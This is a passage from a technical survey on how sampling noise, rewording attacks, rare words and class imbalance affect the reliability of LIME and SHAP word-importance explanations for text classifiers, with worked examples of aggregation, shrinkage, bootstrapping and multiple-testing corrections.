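|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 1,500 | Top 2 | 87–93% | 71–78% |
| Symptoms | 2,500 | Top 3 | 76–88% | 67–74% |
| Film reviews | 4,500 | Top 5 | 82–83% | 72–75% |

Rerunning the explanation on the same text accounts for roughly two-thirds of the words lost after rewording for film reviews, and between a third and a half for the gender-bias texts. Rewording has an additional effect, but anyone who compared only the explanations of the original and reworded texts would greatly overestimate it.

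The search may exaggerate the effect further. XAIFooler compares many candidate texts and keeps the one whose explanation differs most from the original's. Each explanation contains sampling error, so the search will sometimes select a candidate because of that error. Explaining the final text again with new random seeds would show how much of the change remains.

The changed texts also aren't always natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, roughly doubled for film reviews. If a classifier reacts to an odd word choice, a faithful explanation should reflect that.

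Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, looked for the fewest word replacements that would substantially change an explanation. They tested 20 texts from each of the two short-text collections, using the earlier search and a genetic algorithm, which combines and modifies candidate texts over several generations. For some texts, a single replacement was enough. In one description of symptoms, changing "really" to "truly" reduced the similarity between the original and new explanations to 49%.

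The attacks' success rate depended heavily on the similarity measure. Both searches could reduce similarity below 50% for every text on a measure that counts pairs of words in a different order. On a version of the Jaccard index weighted by the words' scores, the better search did so for only 6% of the gender-bias texts and 30% of the symptom descriptions. A claim that rewording "changes the explanation" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the measure and the threshold.

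The synonyms did not always preserve the meaning either. One replacement turned "knees" into "hips" in a list of places where a patient had a rash. In another text, "play tennis" became "toy tennis", and "tennis" rose from seventh place to first in the explanation. People would need to check that the meaning is unchanged before treating such cases as failures of LIME.

### What theory guarantees and rules out

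Users would like a formula for the n they need. Mardaoui and Garreau proved one for LIME, but it is far too cautious to use. For a classifier that returns probabilities, it says how many perturbed texts are enough to bring the whole set of scores within a distance ε of its limits, with a probability of at least 1 − η. Leaving out numerical constants, the answer for a text with d distinct words is

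n = d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

The ε² factor agrees with the square-root rule, since halving the error requires four times as many perturbed texts. The other factors make the number of texts too large to be practical. At the default bandwidth of ν = 0.25, the exponential is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a text with 30 distinct words, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁸⁵ perturbed texts. Even without the exponential, it would give more than 10¹⁶.

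The theorem gives a sufficient number of perturbed texts, so LIME may need fewer. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the scores matched the predicted limits with only 5,000. They acknowledge that the required n becomes unreasonably large for long texts or narrow bandwidths.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, approached the question from the other side and calculated a number below which no method can succeed. They treat an explanation as a message that the explainer has to recover from the classifier's outputs. If k of a text's d words are relevant and every set of k words is equally likely, finding the right set takes

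log₂ C(d, k) bits

where C(d, k) is the number of possible sets and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Five words among 100 can be chosen in about 75 million ways, which makes 26 bits.

Each perturbed text supplies a limited amount of information. In the version of the theory with Gaussian noise, the limit is

½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits

The signal is the variation in the output due to which words are relevant and what their scores are, and the noise is the variation due to everything else. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, each perturbed text gives at most half a bit of information, so finding the five words takes at least 52 perturbed texts. The minimum rises to about 380 at a ratio of 0.1 and about 3,650 at 0.01. Karakaya and Ercetin proved that if a task needs more bits per perturbed text than this limit, the probability of finding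 exactly the right set approaches zero as the task grows, regardless of computing power.

Scoring every word is much harder than finding a few relevant ones. If the largest possible score is ten times the required precision, the approximate formula gives 332 bits for scoring 100 words, compared with 26 bits for finding five relevant words among them. The number of bits needed for scoring grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas finding five relevant words among 150 takes only 29 bits. This is one reason why a method that looks for a short list can use fewer perturbed texts than one that scores every word.

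The 26-bit figure assumes that exactly five words matter and the rest have no effect. It also assumes random noise, but most classifiers return the same output whenever they receive the same text. The noise Karakaya and Ercetin describe is mainly the part of the output that a linear formula can't capture, such as the joint effect of "not" and "bad". A better method might learn from that part, so the limit is firm only for classifiers that behave like a linear formula plus random noise.

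A weaker limit holds without that assumption. If a classifier returned only yes or no, its answers for n perturbed texts could distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases. There are about 75 million ways to choose five words from 100, so finding the right five with certainty would take at least 27 perturbed texts.

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory on simulated data with 12 features, two of them relevant. A search through every possible pair began to succeed close to the predicted minimum number of queries. Lasso regression, which LIME uses to select words, needed more queries, and ordinary regression on all the features, which resembles KernelSHAP, needed the most. When the number of queries is above the theoretical minimum but below what one of these methods needs, the failure is due to the method.

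Another simulation replaced the random noise with interactions between features. Once the interactions were strong enough, both regression methods kept selecting wrong features.

Their image experiment divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more regions while holding the number of queries at 300. The explanation matched the correct region, the face, well with far fewer than 150 regions, but poorly as the number of regions approached 300. A linear regression would be expected to fail at about that point anyway, because it has as many unknowns as observations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that no other method could have done better.

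None of the experiments used text. Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that splitting words into many small tokens could push an explanation beyond the limit, but they leave this for future work.

### Remedies and what they cost

Short texts do not need sampling. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,096 versions, fewer than the number LIME generates by default, so SHAP can calculate its scores exactly.

For longer texts, the simplest remedy is to run the explainer several times and report an interval. If T runs give a word scores with a standard deviation of s, an approximate 95% interval around their mean is

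mean ± 1.96 × s / √T

With ten runs, this interval is the mean plus or minus 0.62 standard deviations. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, but their mean is a better estimate than any one of them. A variant that needs less computation divides one large sample into batches and compares the scores across batches, provided that each batch contains many more perturbed texts than the original text has words.

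*SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) uses such intervals to decide when to stop sampling. Its example is a lender that has to give an applicant the main reasons for refusing a loan, so only the top k features matter. The algorithm stops when the intervals of the top k features no longer overlap those of the other features by more than a small tolerance, even if some scores are still imprecise. One version also concentrates its sampling on the features closest to the boundary between the top k and the rest. On credit data, this needed about a fifth as many samples on average as waiting for every interval to become narrow.

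The intervals must be wider when someone looks at many words at once. With 100 words, about five of the 95% intervals will miss the correct value by chance. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of error among the features. For 100 words and a total permitted chance of 5%, each interval extends about 3.5 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96.

Some methods draw samples in pairs whose errors tend to cancel. In the toy example, pairing each order with its reverse gives "bad" one change of +0.4 and one of −0.4, so every pair averages to the correct score of 0. Pairing won't remove all the error when three or more words interact, but it requires no extra runs.

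In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two measures of how stable a whole explanation is across runs. Both were designed for tabular data. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose three runs select "good, plot, film", "good, plot, cast" and "good, film, cast". Each pair shares two words out of three, so the VSI is 67 out of 100. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the confidence intervals of each feature's coefficient across runs.

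A high VSI or CSI can be misleading. If LIME selects ten words from a 12-word text, two lists chosen at random would share 83% of their words on average, compared with 5% for a 200-word text. VSI values are therefore not comparable between short and long texts. The CSI can be high even when the scores are imprecise, because wide confidence intervals overlap easily.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang's *S-LIME* (2021) sets n automatically. LIME's Lasso selects features one at a time, and at each step S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably still lead if LIME drew a new sample. If the test is inconclusive, S-LIME uses the square-root rule to estimate how large a sample it needs, then starts again with a sample of that size. For example, if the test gives a p-value of 0.20 and the user requires 0.05, S-LIME multiplies n by 3.8.

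Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on medical data. Their harder case was a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 times). They explained the predictions for two patients 20 times each. With 1,000 samples, the top five features from pairs of ordinary LIME runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for the other. With S-LIME, the averages were 1.00 and 0.78.

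S-LIME was allowed up to 100,000 samples in this test, a hundred times as many as ordinary LIME. The comparison shows that a larger sample helps, but it does not show how much S-LIME improves on ordinary LIME with the same number of samples. Its practical advantage is that it can stop sampling early in easy cases. The upper limit is necessary because two features may have the same effect, in which case no sample is large enough to settle their order.

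Yang and colleagues avoid sampling for new texts by training a second BERT model to predict the Shapley values that 25 random orders would give. This approach is called amortization because the computation needed for the training examples is spread over all later explanations. The trained model takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always returns the same scores for the same text. For reviews, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the values from 25 orders, compared with 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 perturbed texts. For sentence pairs, it did worse than KernelSHAP (0.42 against 0.60).

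About 5,000 training examples were enough for good results on reviews. Producing them at 184 seconds each would take 255 hours on one graphics processor. The model would save time over running KernelSHAP with 2,000 perturbed texts per review only after about 27,500 reviews. Each new classifier also needs its own training set. Retraining brings back some randomness, as the rankings predicted after training on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of about 0.76.

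Amortization is particularly risky for studying rare words. The predicting model learns which words tend to matter across many texts, and Yang and colleagues note that it may miss important low-frequency tokens. They suggest starting from its predictions and adding a few sampled orders for each text, which improved the scores on both datasets.

### Why a stable score can still be wrong

The easiest way to make an explanation reproducible is to fix the random seed. Every run then gives the same scores, but they contain as much sampling error as before. A fixed seed is useful for checking someone else's calculation, but the user can only see the error by comparing runs with different seeds.

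Similarly, the scores that Yang and colleagues' trained model gives for sentence pairs don't change between runs, but they agree only moderately with the values it was trained to predict. In a test that masked the highest-ranked tokens and measured the loss of accuracy, these scores were less faithful to the classifier than KernelSHAP's with 2,000 perturbed texts, even though KernelSHAP's scores vary with the random seed.

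Increasing n doesn't help if the method converges to the wrong value. In the toy example with equal weights, LIME converges to −0.13 for "film", a word the classifier ignores. With 5,000 perturbed texts, this score would hardly vary between runs, its VSI and CSI would look excellent, and its confidence interval would be narrow and exclude the correct value of zero.

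## Average word importance when words are rare

Averaging a word's scores over a test set reduces the error from individual explanations, but only if the word occurs in enough texts, and many words don't. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) applied LIME to 2,000 speeches from the Swedish parliament, and about a third of the words LIME selected occurred in only one or two speeches. The average for such a word is hardly more reliable than a single explanation, and in a ranking of thousands of words, some of these averages will reach the top by chance.

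### Five ways to combine scores

Suppose a word occurs in m texts with attributions a₁, a₂, …, aₘ. Papers combine them in several ways:

- Sum: |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|
- Square root of the sum: √(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₘ|)
- Mean absolute value: the sum divided by m
- Signed mean: (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m
- Entropy-weighted score: the square root of the sum, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that is larger if the word's importance is concentrated in one class

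The square root comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used it to choose which explanations to show a user. It ranks words in the same order as the sum.

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, proposed the entropy weighting. For each class c, they take the square root of the word's sum over the texts that the model assigned to c. They then divide by the total over all classes to get a share p_c, and calculate

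H = −Σ p_c log p_c

factor = 1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values of H for any word. H, the entropy, is zero if all of the word's importance falls in one class and highest if it is spread evenly.

The next table applies these formulas to four words for an invented classifier that separates complaints from other messages. "The" and "cheap" occur equally often in both predicted classes, while 45 of the 50 texts with "refund" are classified as complaints.

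| Word | Texts (m) | Scores | Sum | Square root | Mean absolute | Signed mean | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | half +0.01, half −0.01 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| refund | 50 | all +0.10 | 5 | 2.24 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.42 |
| cheap | 40 | half +0.12, half −0.12 | 4.8 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| zebra | 1 | +0.17 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.17 | +0.17 | 0.41 |

The sum ranks "the" first because a thousand tiny scores add up. Both means rank "zebra" first because of one text. The signed mean also understates the importance of "cheap", whose effects are strong in every text but cancel out because they go in opposite directions.

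Entropy weighting removes "the", but it also cuts the score of "refund" by 81% because five of the texts containing it are in the other class. "Zebra" keeps its full score because it appears in only one text, which can only belong to one class. Words seen once always have low entropy, so Van der Linden and colleagues multiply the factor by the square root of the sum. In this example, this barely keeps "refund" ahead.

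Another weakness of the mean absolute value is that positive and negative errors don't cancel out. If an irrelevant word's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, its signed mean approaches zero as m grows, but its mean absolute value approaches 0.04.

### Choosing the denominator

"Mean absolute value" can refer to two different calculations. The formula above divides by the number of texts that contain the word. The SHAP software instead ranks features by their mean absolute score over all examples in the dataset, as Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) explain in *Summarize with Caution*. For a classifier that takes a vector of words, those examples include the texts without the word.

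This can reverse the effect on rare words. Take a linear classifier in which a word with coefficient w is present in a share p of the texts, and use the same texts as the background set. SHAP's formula for linear models then gives it w(1 − p) when it is present and −wp when it is absent, so its mean absolute score over all texts is

2 × |w| × p × (1 − p)

A word with a coefficient of 5 that occurs in one text in a thousand has an average importance of 0.01. It ranks below a word with a coefficient of 0.1 that occurs in half the texts, which has an average importance of 0.05.

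Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, and all ten relied on rankings of this kind at some point in their work. Some complained that the rankings miss features that are rare but have a large influence when present. Okeson and colleagues suggest showing other statistics alongside the mean, including the range from a feature's lowest score to its highest. The range would reveal a word with a strong effect in a few texts, but it also tends to grow with m. For scores that are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected range is 0.06 for two texts and 0.25 for a hundred.

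LIME usually reports only the top words for each text. Van der Linden and colleagues' formula for the mean divides by the number of texts in which the word has a nonzero score, which leaves out texts where LIME didn't select the word. Suppose an irrelevant word's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and LIME reports the word only if its score is above 0.08 or below −0.08. LIME then reports it in 11% of the texts that contain it, and the mean absolute value of the reported scores is 0.10, so the word would appear to matter as much as "refund". Counting the unreported scores as zero lowers the mean to 0.01.

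### How chance fills the top of the list

Even with a suitable denominator, a ranking by average favours rare words because their averages vary more. If a word's scores vary between texts with a standard deviation of σ, its average has a standard error of

σ / √m

Suppose σ is 0.05 for every word in a test set. One word has a real effect of +0.10 and occurs in 100 texts, so the standard error of its average is 0.005. Another 2,000 words occur once each and are irrelevant, meaning their scores would average zero over many texts.

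If the scores follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 2,000 averages will be about 0.17. About 45 of the irrelevant words will score above 0.10, so the real word will rank about 46th, outside a typical top-20 list, even though its average is 20 standard errors from zero.

The individual scores may all be correct. The word with a score of 0.17 may have raised the output by that much in the one text where it appears, because of the words around it. But it is a mistake to treat that score as a description of how the model uses the word in general.

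Van der Linden and colleagues point out that scores from different texts aren't fully comparable. The size of a LIME score depends on the output being explained and on how many words share it. A rare word could get a high average just because it occurs in a very short text.

### A correction for frequency

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld argue in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that averaging word importance favours words that matter in a single insignificant case.

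Mor and colleagues base their own method on Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published two years after LIME. Anchors gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. It keeps one word in place, randomly replaces other words, and calls the word an anchor if the prediction nearly always stays the same. Mor and colleagues count how often each word is and is not an anchor in the texts assigned to one class.

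They then treat the texts as if a random process had produced them. Words that are not anchors come from an ordinary distribution. A word marked as an anchor comes from a separate anchor distribution with probability α, and otherwise from the ordinary distribution, in which case Anchors marked it by mistake. The most likely anchor distribution gives each word the score

(1/α) × (its share of all anchor occurrences) − (1/α − 1) × (its share of all other occurrences)

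Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the first share minus the second. A final smoothing step makes all the scores positive without changing their order. In this invented example, the texts contain 1,000 anchor occurrences and 20,000 other occurrences:

| Word | Anchor | Not anchor | Mean (share of occurrences that are anchors) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 1,970 | 0.015 | −0.039 |
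| refund | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | +0.039 |
| zebra | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.002 |

Ranking by sum would put "the" first, ranking by mean would put "zebra" first, and the corrected score puts "refund" first. The corrected score compares shares of the whole collection, so a rare word can't score highly. Even a word that occurs five times, always as an anchor, would get only +0.010. The correction therefore reduces false positives among rare words, but it also gives low scores to rare words that matter.

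Mor and colleagues tested the method on two collections of tweets labelled for sentiment and two of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or not. They used three kinds of classifier, removed the top 20 words for each class from the texts one after another, and measured the average fall in the probability of that class. The mean did worst. The corrected score did about as well as the square root of the sum and the entropy-weighted score, so this test gives little reason to prefer it over those two.

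The word lists give a better reason. These are some of the top words for toy reviews that the classifier did not consider spam:

| Method | Words near the top |
|---|---|
| Mean | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains |
| Square root of the sum | not, but, it, the, disappointment |
| Corrected score | not, but, disappointment, broke, small |

The correction doesn't remove every common word from the top ten, which still includes "it". In the coronavirus tweets, the correction moved "corona" from 15th to about 750th in the list for positive sentiment.

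Mor and colleagues also checked some of the words by adding short sentences to texts of the opposite class. Adding "People shouldn't fret over this crisis" reduced the classifier's accuracy by 62%, while the same sentence with "situation" instead of "crisis" reduced it by 2%, so the classifier is sensitive to the word "crisis", at least in that sentence. But they wrote the sentences by hand and report no such test for the words that the other methods selected.

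### What carries over to LIME and SHAP

The bias towards frequent or rare words comes from adding up or averaging noisy scores, so it also affects LIME and SHAP. The correction needs a yes-or-no answer for each occurrence, and Mor and colleagues leave adapting it to other methods for future work.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, made such an adaptation for a classifier that detects chatbots posing as customers. They scored tokens with Faith-SHAP, a relative of SHAP, and put those with positive scores for "AI" in one list and those with negative scores in another. They then used a token's frequency in a list instead of its number of anchor occurrences. This makes the correction usable with SHAP scores, but it ignores their size, so +0.01 counts as much as +0.50. An irrelevant token will also score positive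 about half the time by chance.

They did not compare the correction with a sum or a mean, so their experiments don't show whether it improves SHAP rankings. They found that grouping tokens by the purpose of the phrase, such as asking for a recommendation, selected words with a greater effect on the classifier's output than a single list for the whole dataset did. Grouping makes an average more specific to its context, but it divides the texts containing a word among several groups and makes each m smaller.

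### Why two studies disagree about the mean

Mor and colleagues found that the mean was the worst way to combine scores, but they report that it did best on two-class problems in earlier experiments by van der Linden and colleagues. Those experiments applied LIME to a neural network trained on a dataset of 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews, and to a classifier that sorted longer documents into more than two classes. Van der Linden and colleagues concluded that the square root of the sum did not reliably represent the model and that their alternatives did better.

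The way each study removed words probably explains this. Mor and colleagues remove the same 20 words from every text. If each of those words occurs once in a collection of 5,000 texts, at least 4,980 texts stay unchanged, and the average fall in probability must be close to zero. The mean therefore does badly on this measure even if every word it selects has a large effect where it occurs.

According to Mor and colleagues, van der Linden and colleagues instead removed the highest-ranked words found in each text. If a word occurs only once, its mean importance is LIME's score for it in the same text that the test then changes. The test therefore partly checks whether LIME explained that text correctly, and explaining one text is much easier than describing the model's general behaviour.

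Neither measure shows whether a rare word's score would hold in another text, because both studies ranked the words and tested the rankings on the same texts. A better test would rank the words on one half of the texts and remove them from the other half. Such a test could not assess a word that occurs only once, because the word would be missing from one of the halves.

### When common words carry a small signal

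Saynova and colleagues show why deleting frequent words such as "the" and "also" from the list could hide part of what a model does. Their classifier, a Swedish version of BERT, predicted whether a speech came from the Moderates or the Social Democrats, after most names of parties and politicians had been removed. It was right for 78% of the test speeches, while two people who tried the same task on 100 speeches were right 58% and 56% of the time.

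Saynova and colleagues suggest that the people looked mainly for policy content, while the classifier also used small differences in how often each party says common words. A logistic regression trained on the same speeches supports this. Its coefficients, which are a direct measure of what the model uses, show that words such as "också" (also) were informative, as well as "arbetslösa" (unemployed).

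Saynova and colleagues took LIME's top ten words from every correctly classified speech and sorted them by the sign of their scores into one list for each party. They divided the sum of each word's scores by the number of times it occurred in all 2,000 speeches. Occurrences that LIME didn't report count as zero, which avoids the inflated averages described above. They also dropped words that occurred in only one or two speeches, which shortened the Moderates' list from 2,043 to 1,456 words and the Social Democrats' from 2,085 to 1,334.

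The Moderates' list began with "vänsterregering" (left-wing government), "fattigdomsbekämpning" (poverty alleviation) and "bidragsberoende" (benefits dependency), and ended with words for "as" and "one". The ranking separates political content from common words, but the classifier may still use a word that ranks low. A word that adds 0.01 in each of 2,000 texts contributes 20 in total, while a word that adds 0.10 in each of 20 texts contributes 2. The mean ranks the second word higher because it measures how much a word matters when it occurs, while the sum ranks the first higher because it measures how much a word matters across the test set.

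Saynova and colleagues also separated the two kinds of words without using the size of the LIME scores. They embedded the words with a general language model and found the direction in which the embeddings varied most. Political terms tended to be at one end and general words at the other. When the ten words in an explanation were mostly towards the political end, the classifier was right in 186 of 211 cases (88%). For the other speeches, it was right in 1,413 of 1,789 (79%).

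An approximate 95% interval for this difference runs from 4 to 14 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the result doesn't show that relying on political words makes the classifier more accurate, because speeches with many political terms may be easier to classify.

### Minimum counts and shrinkage

The simplest way to handle rare words is to leave them out. Saynova and colleagues required a word to appear in at least three documents, and Mor and colleagues tested a version of the mean that required a word to occur at least five times in the training set. The next table shows how well a minimum works in the earlier example, assuming all 2,000 irrelevant words occur in the same number of texts.

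| Texts per word (m) | Largest irrelevant average | Irrelevant words above 0.10 | Irrelevant words above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 46 | 317 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 83 |
| 5 | 0.08 | almost 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | almost 0 | 2 |

A minimum of five texts is enough to find an effect of 0.10, but a word with an effect of 0.05 would still be hard to tell apart from about 25 irrelevant words. The right minimum depends on the size of the effects and on how much scores vary. It should be a count of test texts, because a word that occurs five times in one text has an m of 1, and a word with five occurrences in the training set may have only one in the test set.

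A fixed minimum treats a word with four texts as worthless and a word with five as fully reliable. Shrinkage avoids this abrupt change by moving every average towards zero, with a larger adjustment for smaller m:

shrunken average = average × m / (m + k)

The constant k is the variance of a word's scores between texts, divided by the variance of the true averages between words. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 within a word, and the words' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.02 around zero, then k = 0.05² / 0.02² = 6.25. The two words from the example now change places:

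| Word | m | Average | m / (m + 6.25) | Shrunken average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring irrelevant word | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Word with a real effect | 100 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

The test set provides estimates of both standard deviations. Words that occur in several texts show how much scores vary within a word. The variance between words can be estimated as the variance of the averages of words with a similar m, minus the error variance of those averages. For example, an average over 20 texts has an error variance of 0.05² / 20 = 0.000125. If the averages of words that occur in 20 texts have a variance of 0.000525, the remaining 0.0004 is the variance between their true averages, so their standard deviation is 0.02.

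The formula assumes that the true averages follow a normal distribution. But most words probably have almost no effect and a few have a large one, in which case the formula shrinks large effects too much. A rare slur that raises a classifier's output by 0.30 in its only test text would get a shrunken average of 0.04. The original score is six standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be noise, and a model that allows for a few large effects would shrink it less. Keeping a separate list of high individual scores and checking them by hand would help find rare but serious errors.

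### Bootstrapping and ranking many words

The bootstrap estimates how much a word's average would vary from one sample of texts to another. It draws texts from the test set at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the test set, then recalculates every word's average. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of a word's averages is its 95% interval.

Drawing whole texts is important because scores from the same text aren't independent. If "refund" occurs 30 times in one message and once in each of two others, SHAP may give it 32 scores, but they come from only three messages. Drawing the scores separately would make the interval much too narrow.

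Even a whole text can be too small a unit to sample. Saynova and colleagues warn that patterns in common words may come from a few people who speak often rather than from a party as a whole. Sampling all of a person's speeches together would account for this.

The bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty of the average for a word that occurs in only one text. That text is missing from about 37% of the samples, and these give no average. In the others the average is exactly 0.17, whether the text was drawn once or several times. The interval therefore runs from 0.17 to 0.17, which makes the least reliable score on the list look the most precise. For a word that occurs in two texts, the interval is still much too narrow, because the bootstrap captures only about half the true variance.

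Rankings across bootstrap samples can help show when a word's average importance depends on a single text. If the word ranks near the top whenever that text is drawn, it will be in the top 20 in about 63% of the samples. A high-ranking word that occurs in many texts would be there in nearly every sample.

A better interval for a rare word uses the standard deviation from other words. With σ = 0.05, the word that scored 0.17 in one text has an approximate 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.27. This interval is wide but still excludes zero, even though the word is irrelevant. That happens because the word was listed for having the highest of 2,000 scores, rather than chosen in advance.

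The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the permitted chance of error among the words, as Kariyappa and colleagues do among features. With 2,000 words and a total error chance of 5%, an average has to be at least about 4.2 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96. A word that occurs once then needs a score of at least 0.21, so 0.17 no longer counts as evidence. The average for the word with a real effect is 20 standard errors from zero, well above the new threshold.

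The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the words that pass, rather than the chance of any false finding, so it may suit someone who wants a list of words to investigate and can tolerate a few mistakes. Either correction has to include all the words considered, even if the published list has only 20.

### More perturbed texts or more test texts

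Increasing n, the number of perturbed texts per explanation, makes each score more precise but does not add any new contexts for the word. The variance of an average is approximately

(variance between texts + sampling variance of one explanation) / m

and a larger n reduces only the sampling variance. Suppose the scores' standard deviation of 0.05 combines a real variation of 0.04 between texts with a sampling error of 0.03. (Their squares add up to 0.05².)

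| Texts with the word (m) | Perturbed texts per explanation | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | 0.050 |
| 1 | 4n | 0.043 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.040 |
| 4 | n | 0.025 |

The second and fourth rows use the same number of classifier runs, but spreading them over four different texts reduces the error far more. Even with unlimited perturbed texts, the largest average among the 2,000 irrelevant words would be about 0.14, still above the real effect of 0.10.

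An experiment by Mor and colleagues supports averaging less precise explanations. They allowed Anchors a higher error rate for each word, so it needed fewer perturbed texts. This made the calculation faster and improved the final word lists in all but one case, where quality fell slightly.

Explaining a prediction doesn't require a correct label, so one can often increase m by finding more texts that contain the word. These should resemble the texts the classifier will process. Sentences written to include the word, or texts from a very different source, could give a precise average for contexts that seldom occur in practice.

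### Confidence intervals for global SHAP

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive formal confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP value of a feature. These intervals concern the true relationship between features and outcome in the population, such as the probability that a message with certain words is a complaint. They do not describe a particular trained model.

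A trained model only approximates that relationship, and its errors also affect the SHAP values. An ordinary interval around the model's average SHAP score would ignore those errors. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that remove their main effect. For the mean absolute value, they also replace |x|, which has a sharp corner at zero, with the smooth curve |x| × tanh(β|x|). They increase β with the sample size so that the curve approaches |x| at a suitable rate.

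The method assumes that any recombination of features from two cases could occur in the population, which is false for words if, for example, "Francisco" never occurs without "San". The usual normal approximation also fails for features with no importance, which may include most of a vocabulary. Whitehouse and colleagues deal with these features by setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the intervals valid but can make them wider than necessary. The guarantees are for large samples, so they offer little help with a word that occurs in one text.

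Someone who wants to know what a particular classifier relies on needs an interval for that classifier, which is easier to calculate. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) note in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that once a model is trained, its Shapley values for independent test cases are independent draws from one distribution. Standard statistical methods then apply. For a word that occurs in many texts, a 95% interval for the signed mean is the average plus or minus 1.96 × s / √m, where s is the standard deviation of the word's scores. The interval assumes that the test texts are a random sample of the texts of interest, including their mix of classes.

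Van de Wiel and colleagues ran a slightly different test, of whether a feature's Shapley values help to predict the outcome once the other features' values are known. Their model predicted how long patients with colorectal cancer would survive without a relapse, and they tested it on 169 patients. In the version of the analysis closest to ordinary SHAP, age contributed about twice as much as gender to the model's accuracy (0.021 against 0.010), but the p-value was 0.045 for gender and 0.286 for age. They attribute the result for gender to the small variation in its Shapley values. Ranking features by p-value would therefore have put the less important one first, and the same can happen with words.

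An interval for a fixed classifier also leaves out the uncertainty from training. If "zebra" occurred in three training texts and all three were complaints, the classifier may have learned to treat it as a sign of a complaint. Another thousand messages with "zebra" would then give a precise average for this classifier, but one trained on a different sample might not use the word at all.

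## Average word importance when the classes are unbalanced

Classifiers often use the same word differently in positive and negative texts, so a word's average importance depends on how many texts of each kind contain it. Even a precise average over hundreds of test texts can change sign if the test set has a different mix of positive and negative texts.

### How the class mix can change a word's sign

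Suppose a word occurs in m₊ positive texts, where its mean attribution is A₊, and in m₋ negative texts, where its mean attribution is A₋. With m = m₊ + m₋, its average word importance is

(m₊ / m) × A₊ + (m₋ / m) × A₋

A word might raise the probability of "positive" by 0.20 on average in positive texts and lower it by 0.10 on average in negative ones. If its occurrences are split evenly between the classes, its overall average is +0.05. If 90% of them are in negative texts, the average is 0.02 − 0.09 = −0.07. The word then appears to be a sign of a negative text instead of a positive one, although the classifier and the two class averages haven't changed. The overall average changes sign when a third of the occurrences are in positive texts.

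The weights depend on the texts that contain the word, not on the test set as a whole. This table shows the same word in four invented test sets of 1,000 texts:

| Positive and negative texts | Share of positive texts with the word | Share of negative texts with the word | Texts with the word (positive, negative) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 10% | 10% | 50, 50 | +0.05 |
| 100 and 900 | 10% | 10% | 10, 90 | −0.07 |
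| 100 and 900 | 45% | 5% | 45, 45 | +0.05 |
| 500 and 500 | 2% | 18% | 10, 90 | −0.07 |

Even when the classes are the same size, a word can occur more often in one than in the other. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) gives two examples from a training set of 20,000 texts, half of them positive. "Rooms" and "sausage" each occur fewer than 20 times. "Rooms" is twice as frequent in the negative texts as in the positive ones, and "sausage" more than four times as frequent. In a test set with the same pattern, negative texts would contribute over 80% of the weight in the average importance of "sausage".

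The mean absolute value can't turn negative, but it also depends on the class mix. If all of the word's scores within a class have the same sign, its mean absolute value is 0.15 with an even split and 0.11 when 90% of the texts are negative. A word that scores 0.13 in every text would rank below it in the balanced test set and above it in the unbalanced one.

The signed average can change sign only if the word has opposite average effects in the two classes. For example, the toy classifier labels "not bad film" positive and "not film" negative, and the SHAP score of "not" is +0.3 in the first text and −0.1 in the second. In a test set made up of copies of these two texts, the average score for "not" is negative if more than three-quarters of the copies are "not film".

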